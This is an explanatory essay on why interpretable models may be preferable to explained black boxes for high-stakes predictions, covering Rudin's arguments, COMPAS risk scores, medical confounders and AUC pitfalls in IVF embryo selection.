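# Interpretable models and black-box models for high-stakes prediction: the case for interpretability and the dispute over accuracy

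## What is the difference between an interpretable model and an explained black box?

A predictive model is a procedure that uses recorded facts about a case to predict something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has a disease, or whether police will arrest a prisoner again after release. Experts write some of these models by hand. In machine learning, a computer program instead fits the model by searching for the formula whose predictions best match the known outcomes of past cases. Courts, lenders and hospitals use both kinds. A prediction is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously harm someone, for instance by keeping a person in prison or sending a sick patient home.

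Researchers disagree about whether high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has made the fullest case that they do, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that attaching explanations to unreadable models is likely to entrench bad practice. Others hold that a more complex model may predict better, and that thorough testing or a good explanation can make up for its opacity.

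Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Outsiders can see which variables go into a complicated public model and examine its parts, but they may not even be able to run a secret one. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, yet Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could follow it if the company published it. A company that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to make it more complicated, since competitors could easily reconstruct a very simple formula.

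An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's predictions that a separate method produces after training. Someone has to check the faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. An interpretable model doesn't need this check because its calculation is the explanation.

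### One defendant, three readable models

Take an invented defendant, aged 22 with two prior offences. A judge wants to know whether an arrest is likely within two years. Rudin prints a model for this task that consists of three rules and a default:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
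3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

This model is a rule list, and its prediction comes from the first rule that fits. Rule 1 does not fit because the defendant is over 20. Rule 2 does, so the model predicts an arrest. For a defendant of 24 with the same record, no rule before the last line would fit, and the model would predict no arrest.

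The list could pass for a probation officer's rule of thumb, but an algorithm found it in data from Broward County, Florida. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed this algorithm, CORELS, to find the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is justified only if it cuts the error on the past cases by at least one percentage point. CORELS also certifies that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better on this measure. Angelino and colleagues warn that the lists only predict, and they do not consider the lists a basis for policy. Rule 2, for example, does not imply that being 22 causes crime.

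A scoring system adds a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Here is an invented one:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 25 years old | 2 |
| Two or more prior offences | 1 |
| Five or more prior offences | 2 more |

Suppose the conversion table gives a risk of 15% for 0 points, 22% for 1, 32% for 2, 45% for 3 and 70% for 5. The defendant has 2 + 1 = 3 points, so the risk is 45%. Anyone can see that the same record would give 1 point, and a risk of 22%, once the defendant turns 25.

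Medicine has hundreds of these scores. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. It gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 if the index is at least 40. It subtracts 6 for being female. A total above 1 counts as a positive screen. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index below 30 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, just enough for a positive screen.

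The third form, the generalised additive model or GAM, replaces points with curves, one per variable. In an invented GAM for the defendant, the age curve starts high at 18, falls steeply through the twenties and is almost flat after 40. The curve for prior offences rises quickly up to about five offences and then levels off. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) points out that people can work the model by hand, by reading a value off each graph and adding the values up. If the baseline is −0.8, the age curve is at +0.6 for a 22-year-old and the prior-offences curve is at +0.4 for two offences, the sum is 0.2. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−0.2), converts that to a probability of about 55%.

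The three forms capture different patterns. In this GAM, two prior offences add 0.4 at any age, while in the rule list they matter only between ages 21 and 23. To make the effect of prior offences depend on age in a GAM, a designer has to add a separate term for the two variables, which people can inspect as a coloured grid instead of a curve.

An interpretable model can still be secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes GAMs with step-shaped curves as currently the most common models for financial risk scoring, and lenders do not want rivals to copy them. The paper proposes giving each rejected applicant a true but narrow reason that keeps the full rule hidden. If the model rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, a rejected 19-year-old might learn only that it rejects people aged 20 or younger with incomes below $5,000. A buyer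 or a court may want a model that is both interpretable and public.

### The same defendant in a black box

Boosted trees are among the most widely used black boxes for tabular data, which consists of rows and columns whose variables are already meaningful, such as age or number of prior offences. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the defendant and outputs a small positive or negative number. The program builds the trees one after another and, as *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) describes, chooses each new tree to reduce the remaining error. In *XGBoost* (2016), the paper behind a common version, the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. With 500 trees, the defendant's risk score is a sum of 500 numbers. Age may appear in most of the trees, each time combined with something else. A judge could read any single tree and still not know why the total came out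 as it did.

A model made of boosted trees can be interpretable. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a popular kind of GAM, is one example. In its basic form, each tree may use only one variable, so all the trees for age add up to a single age curve that fits on a page. This restriction on the model's form makes it interpretable, and any accuracy lost by using a GAM is due to the restricted form.

A neural network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function and feeds the results into another layer that does the same. It may have thousands or millions of weights, and usually none of them stands for anything a judge would recognise. The advantage of neural networks is clearest on raw data (images, video, sound, signals or text), where a single input, such as a pixel, means nothing on its own and the model must first extract meaningful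 features.

Anyone who wants reasons from a model of either type has to add them afterwards. Four kinds of post-hoc explanation are common:

- A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the black box's predictions, either for all cases or, as in the method LIME, for cases close to a particular one.
- A feature attribution divides a prediction among the variables, as the method SHAP does, so that age might account for 12 percentage points of the defendant's risk and prior offences for 8.
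- A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the prediction.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have reversed the prediction, for example one prior offence instead of two.

An explained black box therefore consists of two objects. The sum of 500 trees produces the risk score, but the judge sees the attribution rather than the trees.

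### When a readable form is not readable

Choosing a rule list or a GAM does not guarantee that anyone can understand the resulting model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished several meanings of "interpretable". One is that a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation in reasonable time. Another is that each part makes sense by itself. The three-rule list meets both criteria. A GAM over 300 variables meets only the second, because every curve is clear but nobody can keep 300 of them in mind. Lipton concluded that unwieldy rule lists, deep decision trees and very large linear models could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin and colleagues partly agree, writing that a GAM with too many curves could overwhelm the doctor who has to analyse it.

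Length reduces interpretability less in some models than in others. Rudin gives the example of a lender whose model contains hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal. The full model might run to several pages, but a rejected applicant needs only the one ground that applied, say a recent missed payment together with a high share of late accounts. Other models are only lightly restricted. A designer might require only that predicted risk never falls as the number of prior offences rises. Rudin places all of these on a spectrum, with fully transparent models at one end.

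The standard for readability also varies by field. For tabular data, designers usually aim for few variables, partly because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. An image classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand, so designers of image models look for other restrictions, such as making the model compare parts of a new image with parts of known ones. Actuaries widely accept linear models, ordinary decision trees and GAMs as interpretable, according to *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025), although they have no agreed definition. *GFGE* (2026) defines a model's interpretability as the degree to which a given observer can understand the parts of it that are relevant to a given question. That definition seems the most workable, because a score that a cardiologist follows at a glance may be opaque to the patient.

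The terms are also used inconsistently. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, group readable models and post-hoc methods together as "explainable", the merger Rudin objects to. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) reserves "explainable" for models whose behaviour physicists can tie to physical principles, so by that definition a model can be interpretable without being explainable.

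### How to tell whether a model predicts well

Much of the dispute is about accuracy, which is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model scores six people for their risk of arrest. Police later arrest three of them, whose scores were 80%, 55% and 40%, but not the other three, whose scores were 60%, 30% and 20%. Matching each person who was arrested with each person who wasn't gives nine pairs. The 80% is higher than all three scores in the other group, while the 55% and the 40% are each higher than only the 30% and the 20%. The model therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

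The AUC depends on who is in the sample. Adding three people with clean records, scores of 1% and no later arrest creates nine more pairs, all easy to rank correctly. The AUC rises to 16 out of 18, or 0.89, even though the model hasn't changed. Rudin and colleagues cite a reported AUC in fertility medicine that obvious cases had inflated in this way.

AUC also doesn't account for the size of the scores. If every score were halved, the ranking would stay the same, even though a top score of 80% would become 40%. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 45 in 100 people with a score of 45% are later arrested. A judge who releases everyone below some level of risk needs good calibration, but a clinic choosing among one patient's embryos mainly needs to rank them correctly.

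By either measure, a model can look better on the data used to develop it than it would on new data. External validation means testing the model on data from another place or a later period.

### From parole scores to explainable AI

Researchers faced these problems long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. According to *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), Burgess took 21 items, such as type of offence, and gave a parolee one point for each item on which he belonged to a group with a below-average violation rate. Of those with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four.

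Later tests of the method found that its scores went out of date, even though anyone could read them. Sanders built a similar table from federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and tested it on those released in the next six months. Violation rates no longer progressed steadily from one score band to the next, which is a failure of ranking. Hakeem compared an Illinois table of 1938 with what happened to 1,108 people paroled in 1939 and 1940. Violation rates were consistently lower than the table predicted, by about 13 percent on average, which is a failure of calibration.

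For decades people kept making scores by hand or by rounding the output of a statistical model, while machine learning produced more and more models that nobody could understand. Researchers had been approximating such models with simpler ones since the 1990s, and in August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, invited proposals for a programme on "Explainable Artificial Intelligence". The abbreviation XAI dates from about that time. Rudin presented a first version of the argument against explaining black boxes at a workshop in 2018 and published the full paper in 2019. The paper mainly disputed the belief that accuracy requires a black box. Rudin saw that belief in a chart in DARPA's announcement, which plotted the supposed trade-off without any data.

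The choice between interpretable models and explained black boxes remains unsettled. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) still finds a prevailing preference for post-hoc explanation, and attributes it to the assumption that interpretable models must perform worse. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend interpretable models as the primary choice in high-stakes clinical settings where safety and regulation require transparency, but devote most of their primer to explaining a black box.

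## Why prefer a model people can read when much is at stake?

Rudin would choose a rule list over a black box even if both made equally many mistakes, because people can find the rule list's faults, add facts that it lacks, check the data entered for typing errors and challenge the result. Another argument concerns the companies that sell secret models. Some of these are objections to secrecy or long questionnaires rather than to complexity, and a readable model can have either problem.

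### Faults learned from the data

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables much as a scoring system does, reached 0.77. Another program in the project produced if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

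Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They could have retrained the networks without the asthma variable, but they abandoned them because they could not tell what else was wrong, for instance whether the networks also treated pregnancy as lowering the risk. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

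Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM, with ten extra terms for pairs of variables, to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.849 of a form of boosted trees. The asthma effect appeared in one of the model's 56 graphs, which a doctor could set to zero or redraw. Other graphs looked wrong too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, probably because such patients get care earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the same work, adds that the rules of the 1990s had contained nothing about chest pain, so they had given the researchers a useful but very incomplete warning about the neural networks.

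Rudin argues that if an unsuspected pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, a skilled designer might be able to build an interpretable model that finds it too. This is a reply to people who favour black boxes because they can find such patterns. The pneumonia GAM supports Rudin's argument for one dataset, and the asthma pattern shows that a hidden pattern may be one that no doctor would want to use. Rudin also cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains.

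Rudin's other medical example is about confounders, features that are associated with the outcome in the data but should not drive the prediction. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained one network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

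Much of the higher figure came from differences between the hospitals rather than from the patients' lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1% of the NIH images, so ranking images by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified which of the two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A third, trained only on portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, distinguished emergency department images from ward images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive printed text.

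None of this proves that the pneumonia network used such clues, so Zech and colleagues built artificial samples to test whether it did. The network relied more on which hospital system an image came from when that was a better predictor of the diagnosis. When both systems had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

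Rudin's claim that this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, seems too strong. Zech and colleagues noticed it while using a black box, by testing at another site, drawing heat maps and looking at the images. A readable model might not have made the problem obvious either. When Zech's team divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. The clue was therefore spread across much of the image, not just in a printed label in a corner, and may have been something as invisible as the way each hospital compressed its files.

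External validation is good at exposing confounders that differ between sites, but not those that are the same everywhere. If hospitals everywhere give asthma patients aggressive care, a model with the asthma fault will pass a test at any of them. Zech and colleagues mention a similar problem in images of collapsed lungs. Many of these show the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so a network may learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not had one yet. Finding such confounders requires either someone who knows the field and can see what the model relies on, or a trial on patients.

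People can often repair a black box once they have identified a confounder. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained so that its predictions do not depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or from the back. This network did better than a standard one on another hospital's images. But the method requires someone to know the confounder in advance, so it does not address the unidentified faults that worried the researchers of the 1990s.

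### Facts that the score leaves out

The COMPAS recidivism scores do not take the current charge into account. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a defendant in Broward County who was charged with kidnapping, had no earlier offences and received a score of 1, the lowest of ten levels. Judges are supposed to consider the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the score leaves it out.

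A judge who uses a risk score must still decide how much weight to give facts the score leaves out. In a 2020 reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that a judge who cannot see how much age or criminal record contributes to the score has no basis for weighing other facts against them. Such a judge will either ignore the score or more or less adopt it, and adopting it means that a score meant only as advice in effect determines the decision.

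A readable score would let a judge adjust for information the score leaves out. In the invented scoring system, the 22-year-old defendant has 3 points, 2 of them for being under 25, and a risk of 45%. The judge then learns that the defendant has completed a drug treatment programme. If the judge thinks this matters half as much as youth does, the judge can take off one point, which lowers the risk to 32%.

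But nothing in the table supports "half as much", so the judge is still guessing how many points to add. A judge could also learn that the kidnapping charge is missing from a simple list of inputs, without a readable formula. The formula does help the judge avoid counting something twice. A judge who sees that prior offences already account for a third of the points will be less likely to add more for "a long record". Adding the kidnapping charge to the score may also be a mistake. The charge may be better evidence of how much harm a new offence would do than of how likely one is, and the judge has to weigh those separately.

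### Mistakes on the form

Someone has to fill in the COMPAS questionnaire, which has 137 items, and people make typing errors. Rudin assumes that 1% of entries are wrong and takes a round figure of 130. If errors are independent, the chance of a form without any is 0.99^130, or about 27%, so

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

of forms contain at least one mistake. Two people with identical histories could then receive different scores by accident, which Rudin regards as a kind of procedural unfairness.

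Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS and now trades as equivant, disputes the figure of 137. Its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answered a different critical paper in 2018, says that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 items only serve to identify a person's needs. Six is probably too low a count of entries, because some of the inputs are subscales that combine several answers. Rudin and colleagues accept in their 2020 reply that the score for violent reoffending uses up to 26 items. With 26 entries, the share of forms with a mistake drops to 23%, and with the three entries of the CORELS rule list (age, sex and prior offences) it is 3%.

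A mistake on the form matters to a defendant if it changes the decision, and a mistake on a short form is more likely to do so. One wrong answer among 26 may barely change the total. In the rule list, entering three prior offences instead of four changes the prediction for a 40-year-old from arrest to no arrest. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that 5% of mistakes change the outcome on the long form and 40% on the short one. Mistakes would then change the outcome in about 26 × 1% × 5% = 1.3% of cases on the long form and 3 × 1% × 40% = 1.2% on the short one. The 5% and 40% are invented. Rudin and colleagues do not have real figures for them, and say it is unclear how many wrongful releases such errors have caused.

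Some indirect evidence comes from the Broward County data, in which several people with long or serious criminal records had very low COMPAS scores for violence. According to the company's description of the model, this should happen only if somebody entered inputs wrongly or left them out, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. The clearest case of harm cited involves a very simple score, not COMPAS. In California, someone typed in a criminal-history figure that was far too low, and the defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander.

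A short form makes mistakes easier to notice and takes less work to fill in. Neither advantage depends on how readable the model is, since a model made of 500 boosted trees can use only three variables and a points table can have 130 rows.

### Contesting a score and answering for it

Glenn Rodríguez was a prisoner in New York State with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the parole board denied him parole because of a high COMPAS score. He later found an error in one of the score's inputs. When he went back to the board, it still had the faulty score, and he could not show that the error had made a difference because the company keeps the weights secret. Rudin and colleagues conclude that people need to see how the score is calculated as well as their own answers.

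A recalculation would have been enough for Rodríguez's purpose. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. If so, an official could have corrected the entry and run the program again, which would work equally well with a neural network. A right to a recalculation would therefore be an easy way to deal with wrong inputs.

A defendant who objects to the model itself needs its formula to be public and simple enough for a lawyer and a judge to discuss. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, asks how hard it is for a person to find a job above the minimum wage. A defendant may think that this question penalises poverty, but cannot argue the point properly without knowing what the answer added to the score.

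The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. *Layered Opacity* (2022) quotes the court's remark that the developer regards the tool as a trade secret. The court still allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing. Equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* reproduces the passage in which the court held that this use does not violate due process as long as judges observe certain cautions. One caution is a written notice that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors.

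The court stressed that the score is advisory and that judges may disregard it. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, found this ironic because the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. The judge is responsible for the sentence but cannot defend one of the grounds for it. With a rule list, a judge would have to say in open court that the defendant is 22 and has two prior offences, and the defence could ask whether that is a good reason for the sentence. People who read the model may well decide that it is not. Rudin and colleagues (2021) count this in favour of interpretable models, which in their view let people decide whether to trust a model but do not guarantee trust.

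### Who pays for a bad prediction

A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin calls this a conflict of responsibility and compares it with that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Rudin also cites BreezoMeter, a company whose secret air-quality model Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why it gave that rating.

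Making sellers liable for the harm their models cause would address the conflict directly without requiring anyone to publish a model. But a victim would have to prove that the model was at fault, which is hard when the model is secret. Liability and disclosure probably work better together than alone.

Companies defend secrecy by arguing that nobody will invest in a model that rivals can copy. Rudin and colleagues concede that COMPAS took years of painstaking work and that protecting such work seems reasonable in principle. But they think this protection is unnecessary for predicting reoffending, because academics have produced equally good models and given them away. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum in other fields and then releasing the model. The case against secrecy is more convincing where good public data exist, as they do for Broward County, than where a company has to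 collect its own.

Another argument for keeping a model secret is that people would game a published one. Rudin answers that people can game a model only if its designers chose the wrong measures, because whatever raises a credit score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. Designers can easily meet that standard with age and prior convictions, which a defendant cannot alter, but a questionnaire makes it much harder because a defendant who knew the weights could give the more favourable answer about finding a job. The risk of gaming is therefore at least as much a reason to avoid self-reported items as to hide the formula.

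Interpretable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short rule list is computationally hard, and someone has to decide what counts as readable in the field. Rudin and colleagues add that a readable model tends to reveal problems in the data, which then need fixing. Rudin's answer is that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This is plausible for society as a whole, but by Rudin's argument about incentives, the company pays the analyst while the harm from a flawed model falls on the prisoner. Companies therefore have little reason to do the extra work until a buyer or a regulator insists.

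### COMPAS against a three-rule list

Rudin's most striking evidence is that the short CORELS list predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues compared the two on records of 6,907 people from Broward County, 46% of whom had a new arrest within two years. They divided the records into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part, using rules it had found in the other nine. On average, the rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%. Since the results varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another, this difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. Neither result is impressive, because predicting "no arrest" for everybody would be right 54% of the time.

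The comparison favoured CORELS in one respect, because CORELS learned its rules from Broward County's own records, whereas COMPAS is used by courts across the country. In the same statement, equivant complains that another simple model, which used two questions, had no external validation either. Counting right and wrong predictions also ignores the ranking that the ten COMPAS levels provide.

The data also have problems. The news organisation ProPublica compiled them for an investigation of COMPAS, and Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that a processing mistake in the two-year files left too many reoffenders in the data, so the true arrest rate was below 46%. Both models were tested on the same records, so their tie is more trustworthy than the percentages. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, warn more generally against using these data as a benchmark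 without considering how criminal justice works, including the difference between being arrested and committing a crime.

Even taken at face value, the tie is weak evidence against complex models, because COMPAS is not a complex model. The company's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum of two ages and three subscales, though it doesn't give the weights. The comparison is therefore between a simple secret model and an even simpler public one. It shows that Broward County could have used a free list without losing accuracy, and it suggests that most of the questionnaire added nothing to the prediction. Testing whether complexity helps would require running a complex model, such as boosted trees, on the same records.

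COMPAS is a much better example of the effects of secrecy. According to the formula in Northpointe's guide, risk falls linearly with age. To test this, Rudin and colleagues plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age. These scores belonged mostly to people without a criminal record, so they should have differed almost entirely because of age. They fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, but by only 0.032 a year from then until 50 and 0.021 a year after that. Northpointe replied that the guide was an informal description, not a technical one. By then, ProPublica had already assumed a linear relationship with age in the model behind its charge of racial bias.

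Publishing the weights would have settled the question of age in minutes and let Rodríguez see how much his wrong answer had affected his score, without any change to the model. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make COMPAS public under a patent, which would protect it from copying without keeping it secret. In January 2026 Severson wrote in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* that the weights were still proprietary and that hundreds of jurisdictions used the tool.

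## Why was embryo selection singled out as a case for interpretable models?

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) treats infertility by fertilising eggs in a laboratory and placing an embryo in the uterus. Clinics usually have several embryos to choose from, and developers have built models to rank them. In *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), Afnan, Rudin and colleagues argued that these models should be interpretable and that clinics should not use any of them until the results of randomised trials are available. Rudin's co-authors included the philosopher Julian Savulescu, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the embryologist Yanhe Liu.

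The state of the field explains much of their concern. In a version written for fertility doctors, *Interpretable, not black-box, artificial intelligence should be used for embryo selection*, Afnan, Liu and colleagues (2021) report that almost every model they found was at least partly opaque and that nobody had published a randomised trial. Fertility clinics also had a reputation for aggressively marketing unproven extras. The choice of an embryo, unlike a decision about a loan or parole, determines which person will come into existence.

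### How a clinic chooses an embryo

Hormone treatment makes several eggs mature at once. The clinic collects and inseminates them, then keeps the embryos in an incubator for two to six days. By day 5 or 6, typically two to four have become blastocysts. A blastocyst is a hollow ball of cells with an inner cluster that will form the foetus and an outer layer that will form part of the placenta. The embryologist usually picks one for transfer and freezes any others that seem viable.

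Embryologists traditionally look at each embryo under a microscope at a few set times. They note how far a blastocyst has expanded and give letter grades to its inner cluster and outer layer of cells, though they don't always agree on the grades. Time-lapse incubators photograph every embryo about every 11 to 15 minutes, which reveals events the embryologist would otherwise miss, such as one cell splitting directly into three. The embryologist can record when these events happen and enter the times into a formula, or a neural network can process the whole video.

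An embryo implants when it attaches to the lining of the uterus. Studies of embryo models usually count a clinical pregnancy once an ultrasound scan shows a heartbeat, at about seven weeks. Some of these pregnancies end in miscarriage, so live births are less common. Afnan and colleagues put the average British live birth rate at 26.1% per treatment cycle. Most patients want to know their chance of a live birth, but many developers train their models to predict a heartbeat because that result is available months earlier.

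A better ranking of embryos may not give a couple more children. Tran, Cooke and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning as a predictive tool for fetal heart pregnancy*, point out that a clinic can freeze the remaining embryos and transfer them later, so the order of transfer is unlikely to change the chance that one of them eventually leads to a pregnancy. A good order shortens the wait and saves the couple the cost and distress of failed transfers.

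### An AUC of 0.93, mostly from discarded embryos

Tran and colleagues trained a neural network called IVY on time-lapse videos from eight laboratories in four countries. It predicted a fetal heartbeat with an AUC of 0.93, far above earlier methods. But Tran's team counted discarded embryos as failures, including those with abnormal fertilisation, grossly abnormal form or the wrong number of chromosomes. Kan-Tor, Ben-Meir and Buxboim (2020) pointed out in a letter that most of the embryos were so poor that a clinic would have discarded them anyway, an objection that Afnan and colleagues repeat. Clinics need help choosing among embryos that all look viable.

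The size of the effect is easy to estimate from counts that Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues (2022) give in *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence*. Of IVY's 8,836 embryos, clinics had transferred 1,773, and 694 of those had led to a heartbeat. That leaves 1,079 failed transfers and 7,063 embryos that nobody transferred. Suppose a model always scores a successful embryo above a discarded one but ranks the transferred embryos at random. Its AUC would be

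(7,063 × 1 + 1,079 × 0.5) / 8,142 ≈ 0.93.

A model with no ability to make the choice that clinics care about could therefore match IVY's published AUC of 0.93. IVY may still have had some of that ability, since a model that made a few mistakes on the discarded embryos and had some skill with the rest could also reach 0.93. Tran and colleagues tested the method on each laboratory after training on the other seven, and the AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.95, but those tests also included the discarded embryos.

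Publishing IVY's formula would not have corrected the figure. Berntsen and colleagues compared a later neural network with KIDScore, a logistic regression on features that embryologists record by hand. Over all embryos, the network's AUC was 0.92 and KIDScore's was 0.89. Among transferred embryos, the AUCs were 0.67 and 0.66. Easy cases had inflated the overall AUC of both models. The remedy is to report the AUC for transferred embryos separately.

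Afnan and colleagues make a similar complaint about a study in which a network agreed with embryologists on 96.94% of embryos. The researchers had left embryos of fair quality out of the test, using only good and poor ones. This too is a fault in the test, and it could have raised the score of any kind of model.

### How a useless score can look good

Afnan and colleagues' main example of a confounder is the mother's age. Younger women have more success with IVF, and a network might be able to infer a woman's age from images of her embryos. If the network's score depended only on age, it would still predict success across a clinic's patients, but it would not help choose between two embryos from the same couple.

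They give no numbers, so suppose that a clinic makes 200 transfers, half to younger women with a 50% success rate and half to older women with a 20% success rate:

| | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 50 | 50 |
| Older women | 20 | 80 |

The score is high for every younger woman and low for every older one. Matching each of the 70 successes with each of the 130 failures gives 9,100 pairs. In 50 × 80 = 4,000 of them, the success belongs to a younger woman and the failure to an older one, so the score ranks them correctly. In 20 × 50 = 1,000, the reverse is true, so it ranks them incorrectly. The other 4,100 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The AUC is (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or about 0.66. Two embryos from the same couple always tie, so the AUC is 0.5 when the embryologist chooses between them.

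The example shows only that a product could work this way. The network that Berntsen and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.67 among transferred embryos, almost the same as the useless score's. But within age groups its AUC was between 0.63 and 0.69, while a score based on age alone would have had an AUC close to 0.5, which is good evidence that the network did more than estimate age. These results still don't show how well the network ranks one couple's embryos, because the embryos in an age group come from different women, who also differ in health and in where they were treated.

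A direct test is rarely possible. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* (Kragh and Karstoft, 2021) explains that researchers learn the outcome only for transferred embryos, usually a small fraction of a couple's total. Clinics transfer embryos in order of rank until one succeeds, so nobody finds out whether the remaining embryos would have done better.

Interpretability helps with this confounder if age is an explicit variable, because anyone reading a points table can see that the line for age adds the same amount to all of a couple's embryos. The confounder is harder to detect when information about age is hidden in the image. A points table might give points for fast development, and readers couldn't tell from the table whether fast development was partly a sign of a younger mother. Afnan and colleagues suggest designing networks so that all information about age passes through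 a single unit, which people could then inspect. Testing within age groups is simpler and works for any model.

### Selecting for sex and other traits

Some studies have found that male and female embryos develop at slightly different speeds. A model that gives higher scores to the features of one sex could select for that sex without anyone intending it. Afnan and colleagues object that this may go against the wishes of patients who want the sex of their child left to chance. If many clinics used the same model, it could also alter the ratio of boys to girls in the population. They think such a bias in a black box might go unnoticed until it had affected many births.

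Birth records are a slow way to detect a model's bias toward one sex. If a model raised the share of boys from 51% to 53%, researchers would need about 4,900 births for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance. Chromosome tests can reveal an embryo's sex, so a developer could check sooner by comparing the model's scores for male and female embryos that clinics have already tested. This would not require knowing how the model works.

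A readable model does not make the bias obvious either. The table might give two points for reaching the blastocyst stage early, and people would notice the bias only if they already knew that this feature is more common in one sex. They could then easily change the points, which is an advantage over a neural network.

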